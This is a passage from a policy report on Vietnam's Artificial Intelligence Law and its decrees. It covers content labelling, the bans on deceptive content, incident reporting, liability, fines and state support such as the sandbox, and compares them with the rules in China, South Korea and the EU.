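If a film studio uses the tool to give the singer a part in a feature film, the toolmaker's duties stay the same. The studio must still label the cloned voice, but it can do so in the end credits. The audience may not learn about the cloning until the film ends, and people who see a clip online may never learn about it. It is less clear whether an advertisement shot as a short film can also be labelled this way, because Article 11 doesn't define a creative work.

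### The bans on deceptive content

Content can be unlawful even if it is labelled. Article 7 has two bans on deceptive content, and they differ greatly in what the authorities would have to prove.

The ban on manipulation applies when someone uses deceptive or simulated versions of real people or events to mislead others. The deception must be intentional and systematic, and it must seriously harm people's legitimate rights and interests. A gang that phones hundreds of parents using clones of their children's voices to demand money would meet these conditions, but a single prank call probably wouldn't.

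Article 7 bans using AI to create or spread falsified content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety. The ban applies even if no harm occurs and the conduct isn't systematic. The user's purpose must be to create or spread the content, but the article doesn't clearly require an intention to cause harm. It also doesn't define "falsified" or provide a defence for labelled content.

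This wording could give the authorities wide discretion over political speech. For example, a satirical video might show an AI copy of a minister admitting to mishandling a flood. With a clear label, the video would comply with Article 11, but an official could still argue that it is falsified content and might provoke disorder. Vietnam's record gives reason to worry. Human Rights Watch has long criticised the authorities for prosecuting people who complain about officials online under Article 331 of the Penal Code, which covers "abusing democratic freedoms" against the interests of the state.

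The government says it wants to protect people from deception while supporting the technology. Vietnam Law Magazine explains that the labelling rules are meant to stop people mistaking AI content for the real thing. Hạo Thiên's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation* quotes the minister Nguyen Manh Hung describing the law as a way both to open the path for development and to manage risks. A fake evacuation order during a typhoon could kill people before anyone corrected it, but a ban limited to intentional deception would also cover that case. The Assembly included such a limit in the ban on manipulation but not in the ban that matters most for political speech.

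Newer rules for news organisations go further than Article 7. Decree 237, which details the Press Law and took effect on 1 July 2026, requires them to label AI-made or AI-edited content, including text, that could mislead people. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam requires media to label potentially misleading AI-generated content from July* (2026), the decree also bans them from using AI to create or distribute false or misleading content, apparently whether or not it causes serious harm. Under that wording, an honest error in an AI-assisted article could be a violation. Newsrooms must also keep activity logs for inspectors and hand over AI-generated content on request.

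The Law on Data Security takes effect on 1 July 2027. VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026) reports that it also bans the misuse of data, algorithms and AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security, public order and safety. Because this ban covers manipulation rather than falsehood, it might also apply to a misleading selection of true facts.

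### Labelling rules in China, South Korea and the EU

| | Who must mark or label | Is text covered? | What must platforms do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Providers mark, deployers notify and label | By notices, not by marks | No specific duty |
| China | AI services mark and label, people who post content declare it | Yes | Check uploads and add labels |
| South Korea | Companies that offer AI products or services | Yes | No specific duty |
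| EU | Providers mark, deployers disclose deepfakes and some text | Yes | Nothing under the AI Act |

Vietnam's duties are closest to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Phương Hoa (2026) reported in *EU chính thức áp dụng quy định gắn nhãn nội dung do AI* that the EU began to apply its labelling rules on 2 August 2026. Unlike Vietnam, the EU requires machine-readable marks on text. Its duty to tell readers that text is AI-made is narrower than Vietnam's. It covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A Vietnamese newsroom must label AI-assisted text that could mislead, even though it is already responsible for the text's accuracy. The EU's AI Act gives platforms no labelling duty as such, but the Digital Services Act lists the marking of deepfakes among the measures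 that very large platforms may have to take against systemic risks.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require much more of platforms than Vietnam's law does. A service that generates content must put a hidden mark in the file's metadata and add a visible label where the public might be confused. People who post AI-made content must declare it. The platform then checks the file and labels the post as AI-generated if it finds the hidden mark, as possibly AI-generated if it has only the user's declaration, and as suspected AI-generated if it detects other traces. A user can ask the service for a copy without a visible label but must then label it themselves, and the service must keep a record for at least six months. Vietnam requires hidden marks but does not require platforms to look for them, so many may go unread.

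South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. They must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, label its output and make realistic fakes clearly recognisable. Like Vietnam, South Korea lets artistic works carry the label in a way that doesn't spoil them. A business that only uses someone else's tool has no labelling duty under the Act. The drinks company would have to label its advertisement in Vietnam and the EU but not in South Korea, where the duty would fall on the toolmaker. In China, the toolmaker, the company and the platform that carried the advertisement would all have duties.

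## Who enforces the law, and what support does the state offer?

The Ministry leads enforcement of the AI Law but shares the work with other ministries in their own fields. Article 30 also puts provincial People's Committees (the provinces' executive bodies) in charge within their borders. A faulty surgical robot could therefore concern the Ministry, the health ministry and the province.

The Ministry's specialist unit is the Department of Digital Technology and Artificial Intelligence. Its head, Nguyễn Khắc Lịch, told the software industry group BSA in August 2026 that technology policies could raise issues that several agencies had to resolve together, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment* (2026). Drafts of the law would have given that task to a National AI Committee. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police,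 also has a large role because it decides on the riskiest sandbox tests and drafted the penalties for cybersecurity and personal-data violations.

### The portal and the databases

The portal opened on 28 August 2026. According to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), in the government's online newspaper Báo Chính phủ, companies use it to report risk classifications, register systems, apply for sandbox tests, and file serious-incident and periodic reports. The Ministry uses it to publish assessment results and the outcome of violations. The portal also connects companies to support programmes, infrastructure and shared data.

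When the portal opened, the AI Law had been in force for almost six months and Decree 142 for almost four. A company launching a medium-risk chatbot in June had to notify the Ministry through a portal that was not yet open. Decree 142 had transitional provisions for this period, but Tilleke & Gibbins noted on 5 June that the authorities had announced no formal alternative for submitting documents. Viet An Law told clients that operators of systems in use before March 2026 had to file a notice on the portal by 30 June, two months before it opened. Article 35 of the law gives those systems until at least 1 March 2027 to comply, so a company that missed the June date has a strong defence.

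The law also provides for two databases with similar names. Article 8 creates a national database on AI systems, for monitoring them and informing the public. Article 17 creates a National Database for Artificial Intelligence, intended to hold training and testing data at the state's National Data Center. Nhân Dân's *Artificial intelligence included in the list of 20 national databases* reports that a Prime Minister's decision in force since 19 May 2026 lists a "national database on artificial intelligence", which could be either one. Being listed gives a database official status but doesn't mean that anyone can use it yet.

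### Inspections and suspensions

Inspectors work under Vietnam's general law on inspection, and how often they check a system depends on its risk level. Article 31 requires their requests for information to be necessary, proportionate and within the purpose of the inspection. Under Article 28, the authorities must publish their conclusions and any penalties in accordance with the law, so an offending company can lose customers as well as money.

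The authorities can suspend misclassified systems and, under Article 12, order any system to be suspended, recalled or reassessed after a serious incident. They can also shut down an older system if it poses a risk of serious harm during its grace period. The law sets no time limit on suspensions and creates no special appeal process, so companies have to rely on general administrative law.

### Reporting serious incidents

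Article 3 of the AI Law defines a serious incident as an event in a system's operation that causes, or risks causing, significant harm to life, health, human rights, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment. Disrupting an information system critical to national security also counts. This wording covers near misses, so if an automated landing system brings two aircraft too close together, someone has to report it even if the pilots avoid a collision.

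Decree 142 applies the reporting rules to systems of every risk level. As Tilleke & Gibbins describe them, providers and deployers must:

- send a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent, or within five working days if it is serious but not urgent
- preserve the relevant logs and data
- send a follow-up report within 15 days.

MLex notes that earlier drafts of the decree had tighter deadlines. Companies may still find it hard to tell which deadline applies. VCI Legal tells clients only about the 72-hour limit, for incidents involving deaths, property damage or significant privacy violations. If a bank discovers on a Friday evening that its credit system has exposed customers' data, the 72-hour limit ends on Monday evening, but five working days last until the following Friday. A cautious company would work to the shorter limit. The bank may also have to report the same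 leak under the rules on personal data, cybersecurity and banking, because a report under the AI Law doesn't replace the others.

Article 12 places duties on more parties than the decree's deadlines, which apply only to providers and deployers. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. This is one of the few duties that could apply to a laboratory whose model is used in someone else's product. Deployers and users must record the incident and promptly report it. The duty on users seems to cover even a person talking to a chatbot at home, though it is hard to imagine the authorities enforcing that.

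### Foreign providers

Under Article 14, a foreign provider of any high-risk system offered in Vietnam must have a legal contact point in the country. If the system needs outside certification, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Only six of the 46 listed systems need that certification, and four of those are tools for government agencies. Most foreign companies will therefore need no more than a contact point, and those with only medium- or low-risk systems need no local presence.

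Tilleke & Gibbins point out that Decree 142 doesn't clarify how the stricter rule applies to services offered across borders. Suppose a Vietnamese hospital subscribes through a foreign website to software that controls a treatment robot, and the seller has never advertised in Vietnam. The hospital uses the system in Vietnam, but the seller could argue that it provides the system from abroad. The article doesn't specify whether the rule covers any seller with a Vietnamese customer or only sellers that target the Vietnamese market. It also doesn't define a legal contact point, which might be a law firm, a distributor or someone authorised to receive letters.

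If a Vietnamese firm sells the same software under its own name, the foreign company is only a developer. Article 14 then does not require it to have a local presence, even though it may be the only one able to repair the software.

The EU's AI Act is stricter on this point, requiring non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint an authorised representative in the Union whether or not an outside body has to certify the system. South Korea requires foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative if they exceed certain revenue or user thresholds.

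### Who pays for damage?

Article 29 of the AI Law requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate the victim if the system causes damage despite being managed and used properly. The deployer may then ask the provider, the developer or another party involved to reimburse it.

If an autonomous surgical robot injures a patient in a Vietnamese hospital, the patient has to show the injury and its connection to the robot, but doesn't have to prove that the hospital made a mistake or find out which company wrote the faulty code. The hospital pays the patient, and then has to recover the money from suppliers who may be abroad. Article 29 makes reimbursement subject to any agreement between the parties, so the purchase contract may matter more than the cause of the fault. A large supplier could try to exclude reimbursement in its standard terms, and a small provincial hospital might have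 little power to object.

There are two exceptions to the deployer's liability:

- The victim caused the damage entirely and intentionally.
- The damage resulted from force majeure (an unforeseeable event that nobody could prevent) or a state of emergency, unless another law provides otherwise.

The victim's carelessness is not on the list, although a court might reduce the compensation under ordinary civil law. If a system is hacked, the hacker is liable, and a deployer or provider whose fault let the hacker in is jointly liable. In practice, victims will usually pursue the company, because the hacker is often unknown or out of reach.

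The rule is generous to victims but covers few systems. A tool that reads chest scans isn't on the high-risk list, so a patient whose cancer it missed would have to rely on ordinary civil law. The same is true of most systems that keep a person in charge. If a person approves the decisions of a bank's loan system, the system comes off the list and the applicant loses the claim under this rule. That may be reasonable where the loan officer examines each case, since the applicant can then blame the officer's decision, but an officer who approves hundreds of applications an hour gives the applicant much less protection.

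The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer of defective software liable without proof of fault, but the victim must generally prove the defect. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. In Vietnam, a person harmed by a high-risk system does not have to prove a defect, but their claim is first against the organisation using the system.

### Fines

Violators of the AI Law face administrative penalties or criminal prosecution, but the law sets no fine amounts. One draft would have allowed fines of up to 2% of the previous year's revenue in severe cases, VietNamNet reported. While the law was still a draft, Baker McKenzie explained that enforcing fines would require a separate sanctioning decree.

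No such decree on AI appears to exist as of early December 2026. The Government has issued several penalty decrees in neighbouring fields, which are easy to confuse with it:

- Decree 401 covers the digital technology industry. The maximum is 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million dong (about US$7,600) for organisations, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). It is no longer a draft, and Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) gives 22 December 2026 as its starting date.
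- Decree 415, of 19 November 2026, covers science, technology and technology transfer. It includes violations of sandbox rules, with a maximum of 100 million dong for organisations, as Báo Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026) reports.
- Decree 174 covers online content.
- Decree 330, in full the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026), dates from 19 August.

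Decree 401, which seems most relevant to AI, enforces the Digital Technology Industry Law, whose AI duties and bans no longer apply. Its fines include 10 to 60 million dong for failing to supply data to the industry's national database and 90 to 140 million dong for deliberately obstructing lawful work in the industry. An AI company could be fined for either offence, but these fines don't cover risk classification or labelling.

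Decree 330 may matter more for deepfakes. The Ministry of Public Security proposed stricter measures against false AI-generated content when the decree was a draft, according to Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). If the final text kept those measures, the state can already fine a person who spreads a fake video but still can't fine a company under the AI Law for leaving a high-risk system unassessed, which is an odd order of priorities for a law based on risk.

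Even without fines, the authorities can suspend a product, and suspending a profitable one can cost a company far more than 200 million dong. But suspension is a poor answer to small violations. If the drinks company leaves the label off its advertisement with the singer's cloned voice, taking the whole voice-cloning tool offline would punish the tool's provider instead of the drinks company and hurt the provider's other customers.

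Fines under a future AI decree will probably have to stay within Vietnam's general ceiling on administrative fines, which is 2 billion dong (about US$76,000) for organisations. Báo Văn Hóa's *Phạt hành chính có thể tăng lên 1,5 tỉ đồng* (2026) reports a proposal to raise that ceiling to 3 billion. Baker McKenzie noted that some Vietnamese laws link fines to revenue, but doing the same for AI would probably require another vote in the National Assembly.

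| | Highest fine for a company under the AI statute |
|---|---|
| Vietnam | No amount set yet |
| South Korea | 30 million won (about US$20,000) |
| EU, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, most other violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

For small and medium-sized companies, the EU applies the lower of the two figures. South Korea has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year from January 2026. Vietnam is therefore closer to South Korea than to the EU for now. Even a fine at Vietnam's general ceiling would be a minor expense for a multinational, though not for a Vietnamese start-up.

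### What support is available?

Three of the AI Law's eight chapters deal partly or mainly with developing AI, but much of the promised support doesn't yet reach companies.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Rules in force, portal takes applications |
| Shared state computing, data and models | Rules in force, extent of the service unclear |
| Vouchers for small firms | Rules only |
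| AI clusters | Rules only, no recognised cluster confirmed |
| National AI Development Fund | Promise, planned for 2026–2027 |
| List of applications that must run on national infrastructure | Required by law, not confirmed as issued |
| National ethics framework | Required by law, not confirmed as issued |

### The sandbox

The sandbox is the most developed of these measures. A company can apply to test a system for a limited time under relaxed rules and an authority's supervision. Decree 142 sets three levels. According to VCI Legal, the third covers systems that handle sensitive personal data, state secrets or certain data about children, or that connect directly to information infrastructure critical to national security. The Ministry of Public Security decides on applications at this level. Others go to a ministry or a provincial People's Committee, depending on the case.

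In October 2026 Trần Anh Tú, deputy director of the Ministry's AI department, explained how Vietnamese companies can use the sandbox to test generative AI (Việt Nam News, *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox*, 2026). An approved company receives a certificate that sets the area, duration and scale of the test, the safety and data-protection requirements, and the grounds for stopping it. The certificate also states which legal duties the authority has waived, reduced or adjusted. A company could, for example, be allowed to test a medical chatbot with a fixed number of patients in one city, but would need a new decision to extend the test to another city.

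Decree 142 refers to the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation for exemptions from civil, criminal and administrative liability. A company has to keep to the approved scope and conditions, and may be fined under Decree 415 if it doesn't.

The certificate gives no right to launch the product after the test, but Article 21 lets authorities use the test results as a basis for recognising a conformity assessment or reducing the company's duties under the law. The sandbox is therefore most useful to companies with high-risk systems, which otherwise face an assessment with few technical standards to guide them. A company with a low-risk product has little reason to apply because it already has few duties.

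### Computing, data and language models

Article 16 commits the state to building AI infrastructure and offering it as a public service. The infrastructure includes computing power, shared data, platforms for training and testing, general-purpose models, and large language models for Vietnamese and the languages of ethnic minorities. The case for state funding is strongest for the minority languages. They have few speakers and little digital text, so a private company is unlikely to recover the cost of building a model.

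According to VCI Legal, Decree 142 lets businesses register to use shared models on the national infrastructure. Businesses that contribute data through the portal can receive more bandwidth and computing capacity. It remains unclear how much capacity is available.

The state's own use of AI is further along. Báo Chính phủ's *Triển khai thử nghiệm diện rộng nền tảng AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ministry was widely testing an AI platform for civil servants, with more than 539,000 accounts across all 24 ministries and central agencies and all 34 provinces and cities. The number of accounts doesn't show how many officials use the platform, or for what.

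Article 16 also requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure if the Prime Minister puts them on a list. The stated purpose is safety, security and the ability to control the systems. This list is separate from the list of 46 high-risk systems, so a system could be on one and not the other.

This could become one of the law's most expensive rules for companies that rely on foreign cloud services. If the list included credit scoring, a bank that runs its scoring system in a data centre in Singapore might have to move it. Where the system could go depends on what counts as national infrastructure. Article 16 includes infrastructure that businesses and social organisations have paid for, so the bank may not need a state-owned server. But the article doesn't say whether a foreign company's data centre in Vietnam would qualify. Moving critical systems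 onto fewer, shared facilities also creates a safety risk, because one failure could interrupt several essential services.

### Money for companies

The National AI Development Fund has not been set up yet. Article 22 describes a non-profit state fund outside the regular budget, which can also take donations from Vietnam and abroad. It may accept the risk that projects fail and spend money without regard to the fiscal year, so a laboratory wouldn't have to use up a grant by the end of the year. Baker McKenzie reported that an October 2025 draft of the law set a target of 1 July 2026 for the fund to be running. The Government's implementation plan now schedules the setup for 2026–2027, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*.

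Article 25 offers start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, research groups, and science and technology organisations vouchers for computing, data, language models, testing and technical advice. Start-ups and smaller firms are also entitled to free model documents and training, and to help with the cost of conformity assessments. Decree 142 sets rules for the vouchers, but those for computing will be of little use until there is a service that accepts them.

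In a related scheme, the Ministry is piloting support of up to 3 billion dong (about US$114,000) for experts and scientists to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, according to Dân trí's *Doanh nghiệp vừa và nhỏ có cơ hội được hỗ trợ* (2026). This is more useful to firms adopting AI, such as a furniture maker that wants to detect faults in its timber, than to firms building it.

The clusters in Article 24 are networks of companies, universities and research institutes, with centres in places such as high-tech zones. Recognised members get priority access to national infrastructure and data at reduced prices. They also get help with training and trade promotion. Like the vouchers, these benefits depend largely on infrastructure that the state has not yet built or opened up.

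### The national ethics framework

Article 26 requires the Minister of Science and Technology to issue a national ethics framework but sets no deadline. The framework must be based on four principles: safety, respect for human rights and fairness, human well-being, and responsible innovation. It is meant to guide the writing of technical standards, and the state only encourages companies to apply it.

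State agencies have less choice, because Article 27 requires them to comply with the framework whenever they use AI in administration or public services, whatever the system's risk level. This duty covers the platform for civil servants, so more than half a million account holders may need to know what the framework requires of them.
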